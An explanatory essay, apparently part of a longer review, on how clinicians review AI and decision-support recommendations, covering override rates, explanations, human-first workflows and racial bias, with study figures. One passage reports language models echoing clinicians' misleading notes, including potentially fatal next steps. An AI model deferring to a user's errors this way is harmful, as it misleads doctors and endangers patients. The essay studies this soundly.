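The usual complaint about medication alerts is that clinicians override too many. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which the override rate ranged from 46% to 96% across studies.

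A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians are rejecting good advice. Suppose a system produces 100 alerts, ten of which warn of a real danger. One doctor reads them all, acts on those ten and dismisses the rest. Her override rate is 90%, and she has made no mistakes. A second doctor acts on ten alerts at random and dismisses the other 90 unread. His override rate is also 90%, but on average he will have dismissed nine of the ten alerts about a real danger.

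Alert fatigue can make the first doctor behave like the second. Singh and colleagues cite research that identifies workload and repeated exposure to alerts as causes. If a proper check takes one minute and a doctor gets 60 alerts a day, checking them all takes an hour that she probably doesn't have. In the example, if the hospital removed 80 of the 90 harmless alerts, she would get 20, half of them important, and could read each one. But choosing which 80 to remove is difficult, because she would no longer be alerted to any real danger among them.

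Clinicians also reject recommendations they have read and understood. Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons why. Their main example is a recommendation to start a patient with heart failure on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that reduces the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about a quarter.

| Reason for the override | Example | What it suggests changing |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician knows something the software doesn't | The patient says he isn't taking the tablets on his list | The information the software uses |
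| The clinician disagrees on the same facts | An experienced doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high | The recommendation |
| The clinician agrees but can't act now | There is no time to discuss the drug at this visit | Nothing in the software |
| A local rule takes priority | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The software's knowledge of local rules |
| The clinician lacks skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug and refers the patient instead | Support for the clinician |

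In the first two cases, the clinician may well be right. In the last, the patient waits for a cardiologist even though the recommendation was good. The record often looks the same in all five cases because clinicians don't usually say which reason applies. CDS Hooks can record reasons, but a doctor who has no time to read an alert is unlikely to write a careful explanation for dismissing it.

This creates a problem for software that learns from overrides. Singh and colleagues imagine that 35 of 50 primary care doctors override the heart failure recommendation because they are unsure how to manage the drug. The software might treat these overrides as evidence that the recommendation is bad and stop making it, when it should keep making it and the doctors need help. Acceptances can also be misleading, because a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations appears to approve of them but is exercising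 very little judgement.

Singh and colleagues therefore want developers to treat overrides as valuable data and to estimate each clinician's skill at the same time. They work for Altitude, a company with a live system of this kind, and have not yet reported whether the method works. Their distinction between reasons for overrides is still useful, because a hospital can ask a sample of clinicians why they overrode an alert before it decides whether to retrain them or fix the software.

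### Confidence signals

A general warning makes doctors doubt good and bad recommendations alike. A more useful one would increase their doubt only when the software is likely to be wrong.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial designed to test such a warning. The researchers gave six written cases to 72 physicians with AI training, along with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. The design partly resembles that of the earlier trial in Pakistan, but here both groups received the same errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a coloured signal of confidence in the recommendation for each case. Red meant confidence was below the usual accuracy, and orange meant it was above.

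The researchers predicted that these cues would improve scores on the flawed cases, that red signals would help more than orange ones, and that less experienced physicians would benefit most. Both groups had the same advice, so neither could score higher because it had better answers to copy, as one could in the earlier trial. But the design doesn't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the coloured signal.

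Outside an experiment, the value of such a signal depends on how often it appears beside a wrong recommendation. Suppose the software in the opening example flags 150 of its 1,000 recommendations as doubtful. When the clinician sees a flag, she corrects 60% of wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 10% of right ones. Without a flag, she checks less carefully, and these rates fall to 5% and 1%. The table compares a good signal with a poor one.

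| | Errors corrected | Right advice spoiled | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 30 | 45 | 885 |
| Signal flags 60 of the 100 errors | 38 | 17 | 921 |
| Signal flags 20 of the 100 errors | 16 | 21 | 895 |

With the good signal, the clinician and the software together are right for more patients than the 900 the software gets right alone. She improves the result by doubting the software in the right cases, without any new medical knowledge.

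The poor signal also improves accuracy compared with no signal, because the clinician now accepts most of the good advice. But she misses 84 of the software's errors instead of 70. A hospital that tests a confidence signal should count missed errors and rejected good advice separately, because one may do more harm than the other.

### Explanations

Software can also give reasons for its recommendations, so that reviewers can check them. The largest recent test of this idea is in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that *Nature Medicine* published in revised form in August 2026. It reports two vignette studies, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians.

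The lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI. One gave only its prediction and confidence. Another added a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, and a third added similar images with the same diagnosis. The fourth added a written explanation by a language model. The table shows by how many percentage points people's accuracy changed when they saw the AI's output.

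| What the AI added to its prediction | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more a type of explanation helped when the AI was right, the more harm it did when the AI was wrong. One would expect this if explanations mainly made people follow the AI more often, without helping them tell good advice from bad. Written explanations had the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, they would do better with no AI than with written explanations once its accuracy fell below about 61%, and better with a bare prediction than with written explanations once it fell below about 58%.

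The language model rarely described features that weren't in the picture. In one case, the AI had wrongly classified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, a recognised warning sign. A lay person who checked the photograph would have seen that this was roughly true and might have trusted the wrong diagnosis even more.

With the AI's help, the lay people's overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Most of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. Half of the images showed moles and half showed melanomas, so accuracy on melanomas must have risen by only about one point.

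The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first choice was right for 11.5% of images without the AI and 33% with it, a gain of 21.5 points. The gain was largest when they saw only the AI's prediction (25.8 points) and smallest when they saw the written explanation (17.7 points), but the difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever explanation they saw.

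Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but bad advice also couldn't lower the physicians' accuracy much, because they were right on only one image in nine. A physician who replaced her own wrong answer with the AI's wrong answer would get the same score.

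To deal with the difference in difficulty, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if they never gave a right answer on an image that the AI had got wrong, and found more of them among the students than among the physicians. But a physician who ignored the AI completely and answered 11.5% of images correctly would get two such images wrong 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential. The measure therefore partly reflects a lack of skill. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate before they saw the AI's answers, at 65.8% against 72.5% for the others.

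Written explanations did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy better than it did without the AI, with a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08. This is useful because a reviewer who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague or order another test.

Specialists may also benefit more from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists, whose average accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with predictions and explanations. Even in this group, 20 did worse with the explanations, while 34 did better and 22 stayed the same.

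### Whether the doctor or the software goes first

If anchoring causes some of these errors, a clinician might avoid it by recording her own judgement before she sees the software's output. This is called the human-first arrangement. In the AI-first one, she sees the output before forming her judgement.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a human-first or an AI-first group. In the human-first group, people made a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and could then change their answer. In the AI-first group, they saw the output before making a diagnosis and then reconsidered it with the output hidden. The order made little difference to the accuracy of the final answers. The gap was 0.5 percentage points among lay people and 2.0 among physicians, and chance could explain both. With only 153 physicians, however, the study could have missed a real difference of several points.

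The AI-first arrangement did increase the proportion of physicians who counted as deferential, by 19 percentage points among those who saw written explanations. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which could be due to chance. The physicians' result suggests that the AI has more influence when it goes first, though the measure has the weakness already described.

The preprint made stronger claims about order than these results support. Its abstract reported that showing the AI's suggestion first worsened outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong, and its discussion called the findings clear evidence for a human-first workflow. The published abstract, reproduced by Stanford University, says only that showing the suggestion first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". The other main conclusions are unchanged. The published abstract still describes experienced physicians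 as resilient, and Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, repeats the figures of about 13% and 21% for written explanations in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, its account of the published study.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two orders, in a trial of 70 US doctors. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In the AI-first group, they saw its analysis before writing their own. In the human-first group, they wrote their answers, pasted them into the system with the case and could then revise them. The system could also compare the doctor's diagnoses with its own and criticise each one.

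The doctors scored 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the human-first group. The 3.0-point difference could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). The human-first doctors had scored 75% before they consulted the AI, and the AI alone scored 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did about 9% better, a statistically significant difference.

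This is weak evidence that consulting the AI first is safer. The AI did better than the doctors on these cases, so anything that made them follow it more closely, including anchoring, would have raised their average score. The researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't test which order works better when the AI is wrong.

Human-first systems keep a record of the doctor's original opinion, an advantage that doesn't appear in the scores. This let Everett and colleagues see that consulting the AI improved the answers on diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. In an AI-first system, nobody can tell which of the doctor's mistakes came from the software. The doctors themselves may not be able to tell either, since more than 95% of them said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses.

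Human-first may take longer. Cases took an average of 688 seconds, compared with 631 for AI-first, although the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, which would add about half an hour a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients.

In the trial, the AI's supposedly independent analysis also tended to agree with the human-first doctors' own answers, which they had pasted into the software. In a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of human-first cases but only 3% of AI-first cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample was small, and the researchers decided on this analysis only after the trial.

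A larger follow-up found the same drift in other models. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. They gave each model a case alone, with notes from an expert whose list included the right diagnosis, and with misleading notes that left it out. They told the models to do their own analysis. The models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average with the expert's notes, though some of this was copying, and 5.4 points less often with the misleading notes.

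The misleading notes affected some models much more than others. GPT-4o included the right diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often when it had them, while Gemini 3 Pro was barely affected. The notes also proposed harmful next steps, some of which clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps, while Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11% at its highest reasoning setting.

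When the software repeats a doctor's mistake, she may take it as confirmation from a second source. This is the double-counting problem again, but here the software has copied its evidence from her. Lopez and colleagues reduced the drift in three models by telling them that the clinician was uncertain. They also ran each model 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, which reduced the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5% across all the models.

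A hospital could avoid much of the problem by having the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and hide the result until she has recorded her own. This would prevent either initial answer from influencing the other. Both might still contain the same mistake if the record was misleading.

### The gap between skin tones

In both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, half of the images showed light skin and half showed dark skin. With the AI, the gap in lay people's accuracy between the two fell from about 3.3 percentage points to 1.7, and the physicians' gap fell from 4.6 points to 2.9. The remaining gaps were too small to distinguish from chance but may still be real. The physicians' gap was statistically uncertain even before they saw the AI.

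The improvement may have come from following the AI's advice rather than from people getting better at diagnosing dark skin. The researchers had trained the lay people's AI to perform evenly across skin tones, and had balanced the images in both experiments. People who follow advice that is about equally accurate for two groups will tend to become about equally accurate for both, even if they never examine the advice. A less accurate AI can have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment that Xu and colleagues discuss, primary care physicians used an AI that was right only 47% of the time, and the accuracy gap between skin tones widened.

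## Whether human review reduces discrimination

Suppose a model misses a disease in 10% of the people in group A who have it and in 20% of those in group B. If a clinician sees 20 people from group B with the disease, the model will miss four of them on average, compared with two if it worked as well as it does for group A. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. A model that misses 20% of cases overall would still miss two or fewer out of 20 about 21% of the time.

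The usual standard for a reliable comparison is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If the two miss rates are p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²,

where 7.85 comes from the chosen standard. For miss rates of 20% and 10%, this gives 7.85 × 0.25/0.01, or about 200 patients in each group. They must all have the disease. If one in ten of the people she tests has it, she would have to test about 2,000 from each group and later learn which cases the model had missed. For miss rates of 12% and 10%, she would need about 3,800 patients with the disease in each group. Ten clinicians with 20 such patients from each group could detect the larger difference by pooling their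 records, though none of them could do it alone.

### How review changes a gap

A reviewer can reduce a gap between groups without noticing it. The table shows what happens to every 100 people with the disease in each group, depending on how many of the model's missed cases she corrects.

| Misses she corrects | Still missed in group A | Still missed in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 10 |
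| 30% in both groups | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| 30% in group A, 65% in group B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 30% in group A, 10% in group B | 7 | 18 | 11 |

If she catches the same share of errors in both groups, fewer people are missed in each, but people in group B are still twice as likely to be missed. To close the gap, she would have to catch more than twice as large a share of the errors in group B as in group A. In the last row, her review helps both groups but widens the gap. This could happen if her training never covered how the disease looks in group B.

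Human review can also create a gap in missed cases between groups. Suppose the model misses 10% of cases in both groups and the clinician corrects 30% of those misses in both. If the clinician also wrongly dismisses 1% of the model's correct detections in group A and 6% in group B, the final decisions miss about 8% of cases in group A and 12% in group B.

To find out whether human review reduces discrimination, researchers need to compare the gap between patient groups in the model's recommendations with the same gap in the final decisions. Most experiments instead compare clinicians who see biased advice with clinicians who see none. That measures how much the advice harms clinicians' decisions, but not how much of the model's bias the clinicians remove.

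### Doctors and the care-programme algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) provides the closest available comparison from live care. It examined the use of the care-programme algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large US academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The programme gave people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people in the US each year.

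The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment. Primary care doctors with patients above the 55th percentile received information from those patients' records and a prompt to consider the programme. Doctors received no prompt for patients below the 55th percentile, so they had no recommendation to review.

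The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both races. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases could all contribute to the lower spending on Black patients.

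To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, so it shows the size of the bias, but the hospital could not have used it to select patients.

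The researchers then compared the patients who had actually joined the programme, 1.3% of the sample, with those who would have been chosen under four other rules. Two of these rules kept the actual enrolment rate at each level of the score and changed only which patients were chosen at that level.

| How patients are chosen | Black share of those enrolled | Share of the whole sample's active chronic conditions |
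|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost in the sample | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health in the sample | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Choosing at random among patients with similar scores shows what enrolment would look like if doctors followed the score and ignored race and health. The share of Black patients among those actually enrolled was only 0.9 percentage points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.83). Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the result is also consistent with no correction.

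This may be because the patients who joined had about as many illnesses as patients picked at random from those with similar scores, as the last column shows. If doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the Black share would have risen to 26.9% without anyone having to notice a racial pattern. The researchers made those predictions from data the hospital already had.

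Enrolment depended on doctors' decisions and on administrative factors that the simulations leave out, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they had continuous insurance. The study had no comparison group whose doctors chose patients without seeing the algorithm's results, so it can't show whether the algorithm made doctors' choices more or less fair.

Changing the algorithm's label reduced the disparity much more than the doctors did. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost as the label with an index that combined predicted health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

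### Clinicians who see deliberately biased advice

A systematically biased model makes errors more often, or in a particular direction, for one group of patients. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) trained models to be biased and tested whether clinicians could avoid being misled by them. Their vignette study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it.

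Each clinician was asked to diagnose two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, describes one bias, which was to predict a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed with each type of advice.

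| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps appeared to recover 2.3 points of the loss, but this could be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2). In principle, they could have exposed the bias in a single case, without anyone counting errors across hundreds of patients. Malcom and Smith report that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw the highlighted bones still had to work out that the model was using them as a sign of age and that age was driving the diagnosis. Many were not looking for this kind of problem. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that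 models could be systematically biased.

A hospital that measured only overall accuracy could miss this harm. Suppose 10% of its patients are over 80, the model is biased only about them, and accuracy changes as it did in the experiment without heat maps. Accuracy would rise by 2.9 points for 90% of patients and fall by 11.3 points for those over 80, an average gain of about 1.5 points. The average gain would disappear only if the bias affected about a fifth of patients.

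The experiment shows that biased advice made clinicians less accurate than they were without advice. Its main results don't compare the clinicians with the biased model acting alone, so the clinicians may still have corrected many of the model's errors.

### Instructions and flags

The wording of biased advice may affect how much harm it does. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man having a mental health emergency. They had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether he was Caucasian or African-American, and whether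 the summary indicated that he was Muslim or didn't mention religion.

One group had no AI. The others saw advice from a language model, which was either unbiased or had been trained to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants got the advice as an instruction, such as to call for police help. Others saw a flag for risk of violence, or no flag if the model's recommendation was medical help.

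The table gives the odds ratios for clinicians. A ratio of 1 means they were equally likely to call the police for both groups of patients. If they called the police for 40% of Caucasian men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 51% of African-American men.

| What clinicians saw | African-American compared with Caucasian (95% interval) | Muslim compared with religion not mentioned (95% interval) |
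|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 (0.60 to 1.17) | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) |
| Biased instructions | 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25) | 1.49 (1.01 to 2.21) |
| Biased flags | 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) | 0.79 (0.53 to 1.18) |

Clinicians' decisions showed no measurable disparity without AI, but biased instructions introduced one. Clinical expertise did little to prevent this, since the ratios for non-experts who saw biased instructions were 1.55 and 1.72.

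Neither disparity was statistically significant with flags. However, each group that saw biased advice had only 79 to 90 clinicians, and the interval for race with biased flags extends to 1.65, higher than the estimate for biased instructions. The result therefore supports flags over instructions but doesn't prove that flags are harmless.

Clinicians who saw fair flags tended to follow them, with an odds ratio of 1.57 for calling the police when the model flagged a risk. Those who saw biased flags did not (0.87), although nobody had told them which model they had. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many men that its advice seemed unreasonable. If so, the clinicians resisted it because they noticed too many flags overall, and they might have missed bias against one group in a model that flagged a normal number of people.

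The main results don't compare the disparity in the model's advice with the disparity in the clinicians' decisions, so they can't show how much of the bias clinicians removed. A hospital might reasonably conclude that a flag is safer than an instruction, but it would need that comparison to know whether having a clinician review either one is enough.

### The clinician's own bias

In the crisis-line experiment, the clinicians who had no AI showed no measurable bias, but they may have guarded against it because the summaries stated the men's race outright. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, voice or photograph might have revealed biases that the text did not.

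Other evidence suggests that clinicians can affect how fair care is. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or White primary care provider. Those assigned a Black provider took up more of the recommended preventive care. The difference could come from communication or the patient's trust in the provider, as well as from prejudice. Even if a reviewer corrected the software's recommendation, the patient might not accept the corrected one.

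Clinicians can also be less accurate for one group because they have seen fewer patients from it. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians on photographs of skin diseases. Participants gave up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, then saw an AI's suggestion and could add it to their list.

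Before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, the primary care physicians listed the right diagnosis for 19% of images, and their lists were four percentage points less accurate for dark skin than for light skin. The gap was seven points among those who said they saw mostly or only white patients. Dermatologists listed the right diagnosis for 38% of images. Their lists were three points less accurate for dark skin, a difference that could be due to chance. Their first choices were five points less accurate for dark skin, which was statistically significant.

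In the earlier experiment that Xu and colleagues discuss, the researchers used one AI that was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin tones, and an artificially improved version that was right 84% of the time. The AI's advice improved the accuracy of both kinds of doctor by more than 33%, but the accuracy gap between skin tones widened among primary care physicians, so fair advice doesn't always narrow it.

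Even if an AI is equally accurate for light and dark skin, it could widen the gap in doctors' accuracy if they use its advice unequally. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that doctors alone are right about 20% of images of light skin and 16% of images of dark skin, and the AI is right about 47% of each, including 47% of those the doctors get wrong. If doctors accept 70% of the AI's correct suggestions on images they would otherwise get wrong, their accuracy rises to about 46% for light skin and 44% for dark skin, and the gap shrinks. If they accept 70% for light skin but only 60% for dark skin, their accuracy is about 46% and 40%, and the gap grows to nearly seven points.

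It could also happen because the AI's correct answers for dark skin are mostly on images the doctors had already diagnosed correctly, so its advice adds less. A hospital would have to compare doctors' answers before and after the advice, separately for each skin tone, to tell these explanations apart. The remedies would differ, since training doctors to accept more of the advice wouldn't help if it contained little they didn't know.

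In a smaller trial, advice from the language model GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about chest pain about equally for a white male patient and a Black female patient. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial of AI assistance* (Goh et al., 2025), 50 US physicians watched a video of one of the two patients, answered questions about the patient's risk and treatment, and could revise their answers after seeing the advice. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman.

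The advice therefore left the original gap almost unchanged. With so few physicians, though, the trial could have missed a substantial difference between the two gains. Because race and sex changed together, the trial can't separate their effects. The researchers also didn't deliberately bias the advice, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have noticed advice that favoured one patient.

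Clinicians' biased judgements vary more than a program's. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* gives the example of a Colombian asylum applicant in Miami, who was almost 17 times more likely to be allowed to stay with the most lenient judge in the building than with the strictest. In the paper's computer simulations, biased advice from an algorithm influenced decisions more than equally biased advice from people, because the algorithm's advice was more consistent. Replacing highly variable human judgements with an algorithm's could make decisions fairer, but if the algorithm is highly biased, its consistency can make them less fair. The simulations included no clinicians, so they show how this could happen in a hospital but not how often it does.

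### Warning reviewers about bias

Most of the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues didn't know about systematic bias, so one possible remedy is to tell them about it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments, though not on clinicians. The participants were 175 university students in the first experiment, and 198 and 243 people recruited online in the second and third.

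Participants had to imagine that they were clinicians and diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI was right about most samples but always wrong about those with one particular mix, such as 40% dark cells and 60% light. Its bias therefore concerned cell colour and not a group of patients.

People classified 60 samples with the AI's advice and then 25 without it. In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and another that 80% were correct. In the other experiments, the warning was that AI systems can be biased and make errors. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

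| Experiment and information given | Errors with the AI's advice | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no information about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

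The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions, in which the AI either diagnosed the disease in healthy patients or missed it in ill ones.

In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted stage. The general warning worked in the second experiment but had no significant effect in the third while the AI was giving advice. Warned participants in the third experiment followed about a third of the AI's wrong recommendations, although the samples contained enough information for people without AI to get them right almost every time.

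People also kept making the AI's mistake after it was switched off. Vicente and Matute think the warning reduced this effect in the third experiment, because unwarned participants made significantly more errors than those who had never had AI, while warned participants did not. But the difference between warned and unwarned participants (15% against 24%) was not significant, so the evidence that the warning helped is weak. If clinicians learn biases in the same way, biased software could also affect patients it never assesses.

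In the first experiment, the warnings did little harm when the AI was right. They may do more harm in a clinic, because the experiment's participants could diagnose most samples without help and lost almost nothing by ignoring the AI.

A general warning also omits the information a reviewer needs most, namely whose recommendations are likely to be wrong and in which direction. NICE's warning that risk scores may be too low for people with HIV includes both. In the example at the start of this section, a clinician who knew that the model missed twice as many cases in group B could examine people in that group more closely when the model found nothing. She would probably also send more of them for unnecessary tests.

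### Bias in language models' recommendations

Language models can pass tests for openly prejudiced statements and still associate groups of patients with good or bad qualities. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek's models, for such associations between May and July 2025, with no clinician reviewing the output.

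In one task, the models had to assign words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" to one of two groups of patients. The researchers scored the answers from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association and positive scores mean the answers followed a stereotype. The average score was 0.61 for topics related to race and 0.56 for topics related to socioeconomic status. Models that work through a problem step by step before answering were not significantly less biased.

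In another task, a model wrote short profiles of two patients, one white and one Black, and then chose which was more likely to be "adherent" and which "resistant". This is closer to a clinical judgement, since a doctor who expects a patient not to take a drug may not offer it. The researchers also paired the two kinds of task, and stronger stereotypes in the word task predicted more stereotyped choices.

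The tests probably exaggerate how often the models would treat real patients differently by race. Each model had to assign one patient to each description and could not answer that race gave no reason to choose. It also invented the patients, whereas in a clinic it would have a medical history to consider. The results show that the associations exist and can affect choices, but not how often they would change a prescription or referral.

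Jia, Wen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that clinicians should treat the models' output as a fallible second opinion, so that human judgement remains the "ultimate safeguard" for fair care. Their study had no human reviewers, so it can't support this conclusion. The crisis-line experiment did give clinicians biased advice from a language model, and they followed it when it was phrased as an instruction.

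Bias of this kind is also hard to see in a single recommendation. If a model suggests a simpler treatment because a Black patient may struggle to take tablets regularly, her doctor can check whether the record supports that. But the doctor can't see what the model would have suggested for a white patient with the same record. The hospital can find out by running the record through the model twice, changing only the patient's race. It would have to run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and repeat the test for many patients, because one changed recommendation doesn't reveal a pattern.

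A test like this finds only differences caused by the details the hospital changes. The care-programme algorithm didn't use race, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. To find the algorithm's bias, researchers had to compare the scores with how ill the patients were.

### The comparisons still missing

None of the experiments shows both how large the model's own gap between patient groups was and how much of it remained after clinicians reviewed the recommendations. Obermeyer and colleagues come closest, with a simulation of doctors who simply follow the score. The table lists what each study tested and what further comparison it would need.

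| Study | Reviewer | Source of bias | Effect of review or advice | Setting | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obermeyer and colleagues | Primary care doctors | Cost used as the label | Black share of 19.2%, against 18.3% with random choice at the same scores; could be chance | Live care, analysed afterwards | Doctors choosing without the algorithm |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Models trained to be biased | Accuracy 11.3 points lower than without AI, or 9.1 points lower with heat maps | Written cases with X-rays | The biased models acting alone |
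| Adam and colleagues | 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts | Language model trained to be biased | Instructions created a disparity; flags caused no significant one | Written cases | The disparity in the model's own advice |
| Groh and colleagues | 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians | Doctors' lower accuracy on dark skin | Fair advice widened the gap among primary care physicians | Photographs | Advice that was less accurate for one skin tone |
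| Goh and colleagues | 50 physicians | None added by the researchers | Similar gains for both patients | Video of a patient | Advice known to favour one patient |
| Vicente and Matute | Students and online recruits | AI always wrong about one mix of cells | Warnings reduced errors in some experiments but not reliably | Invented diagnostic task | Clinicians reviewing advice biased against a group of patients |
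| Jia, Wen and colleagues | None | Associations in language models | Not tested | Computer tests | The same output after a clinician's review |

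## What happens to patients when review runs in live care

A hospital that installs software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can compare its patients with similar patients treated without the software. That would show whether doctors using the software do better than doctors alone, but not whether the doctors improve on the software. To find that out, the hospital would have to let the software start treatment by itself for some patients and have doctors check every warning for the others. It could also keep review for all patients and compare two forms of it, such as review by one person or by two.

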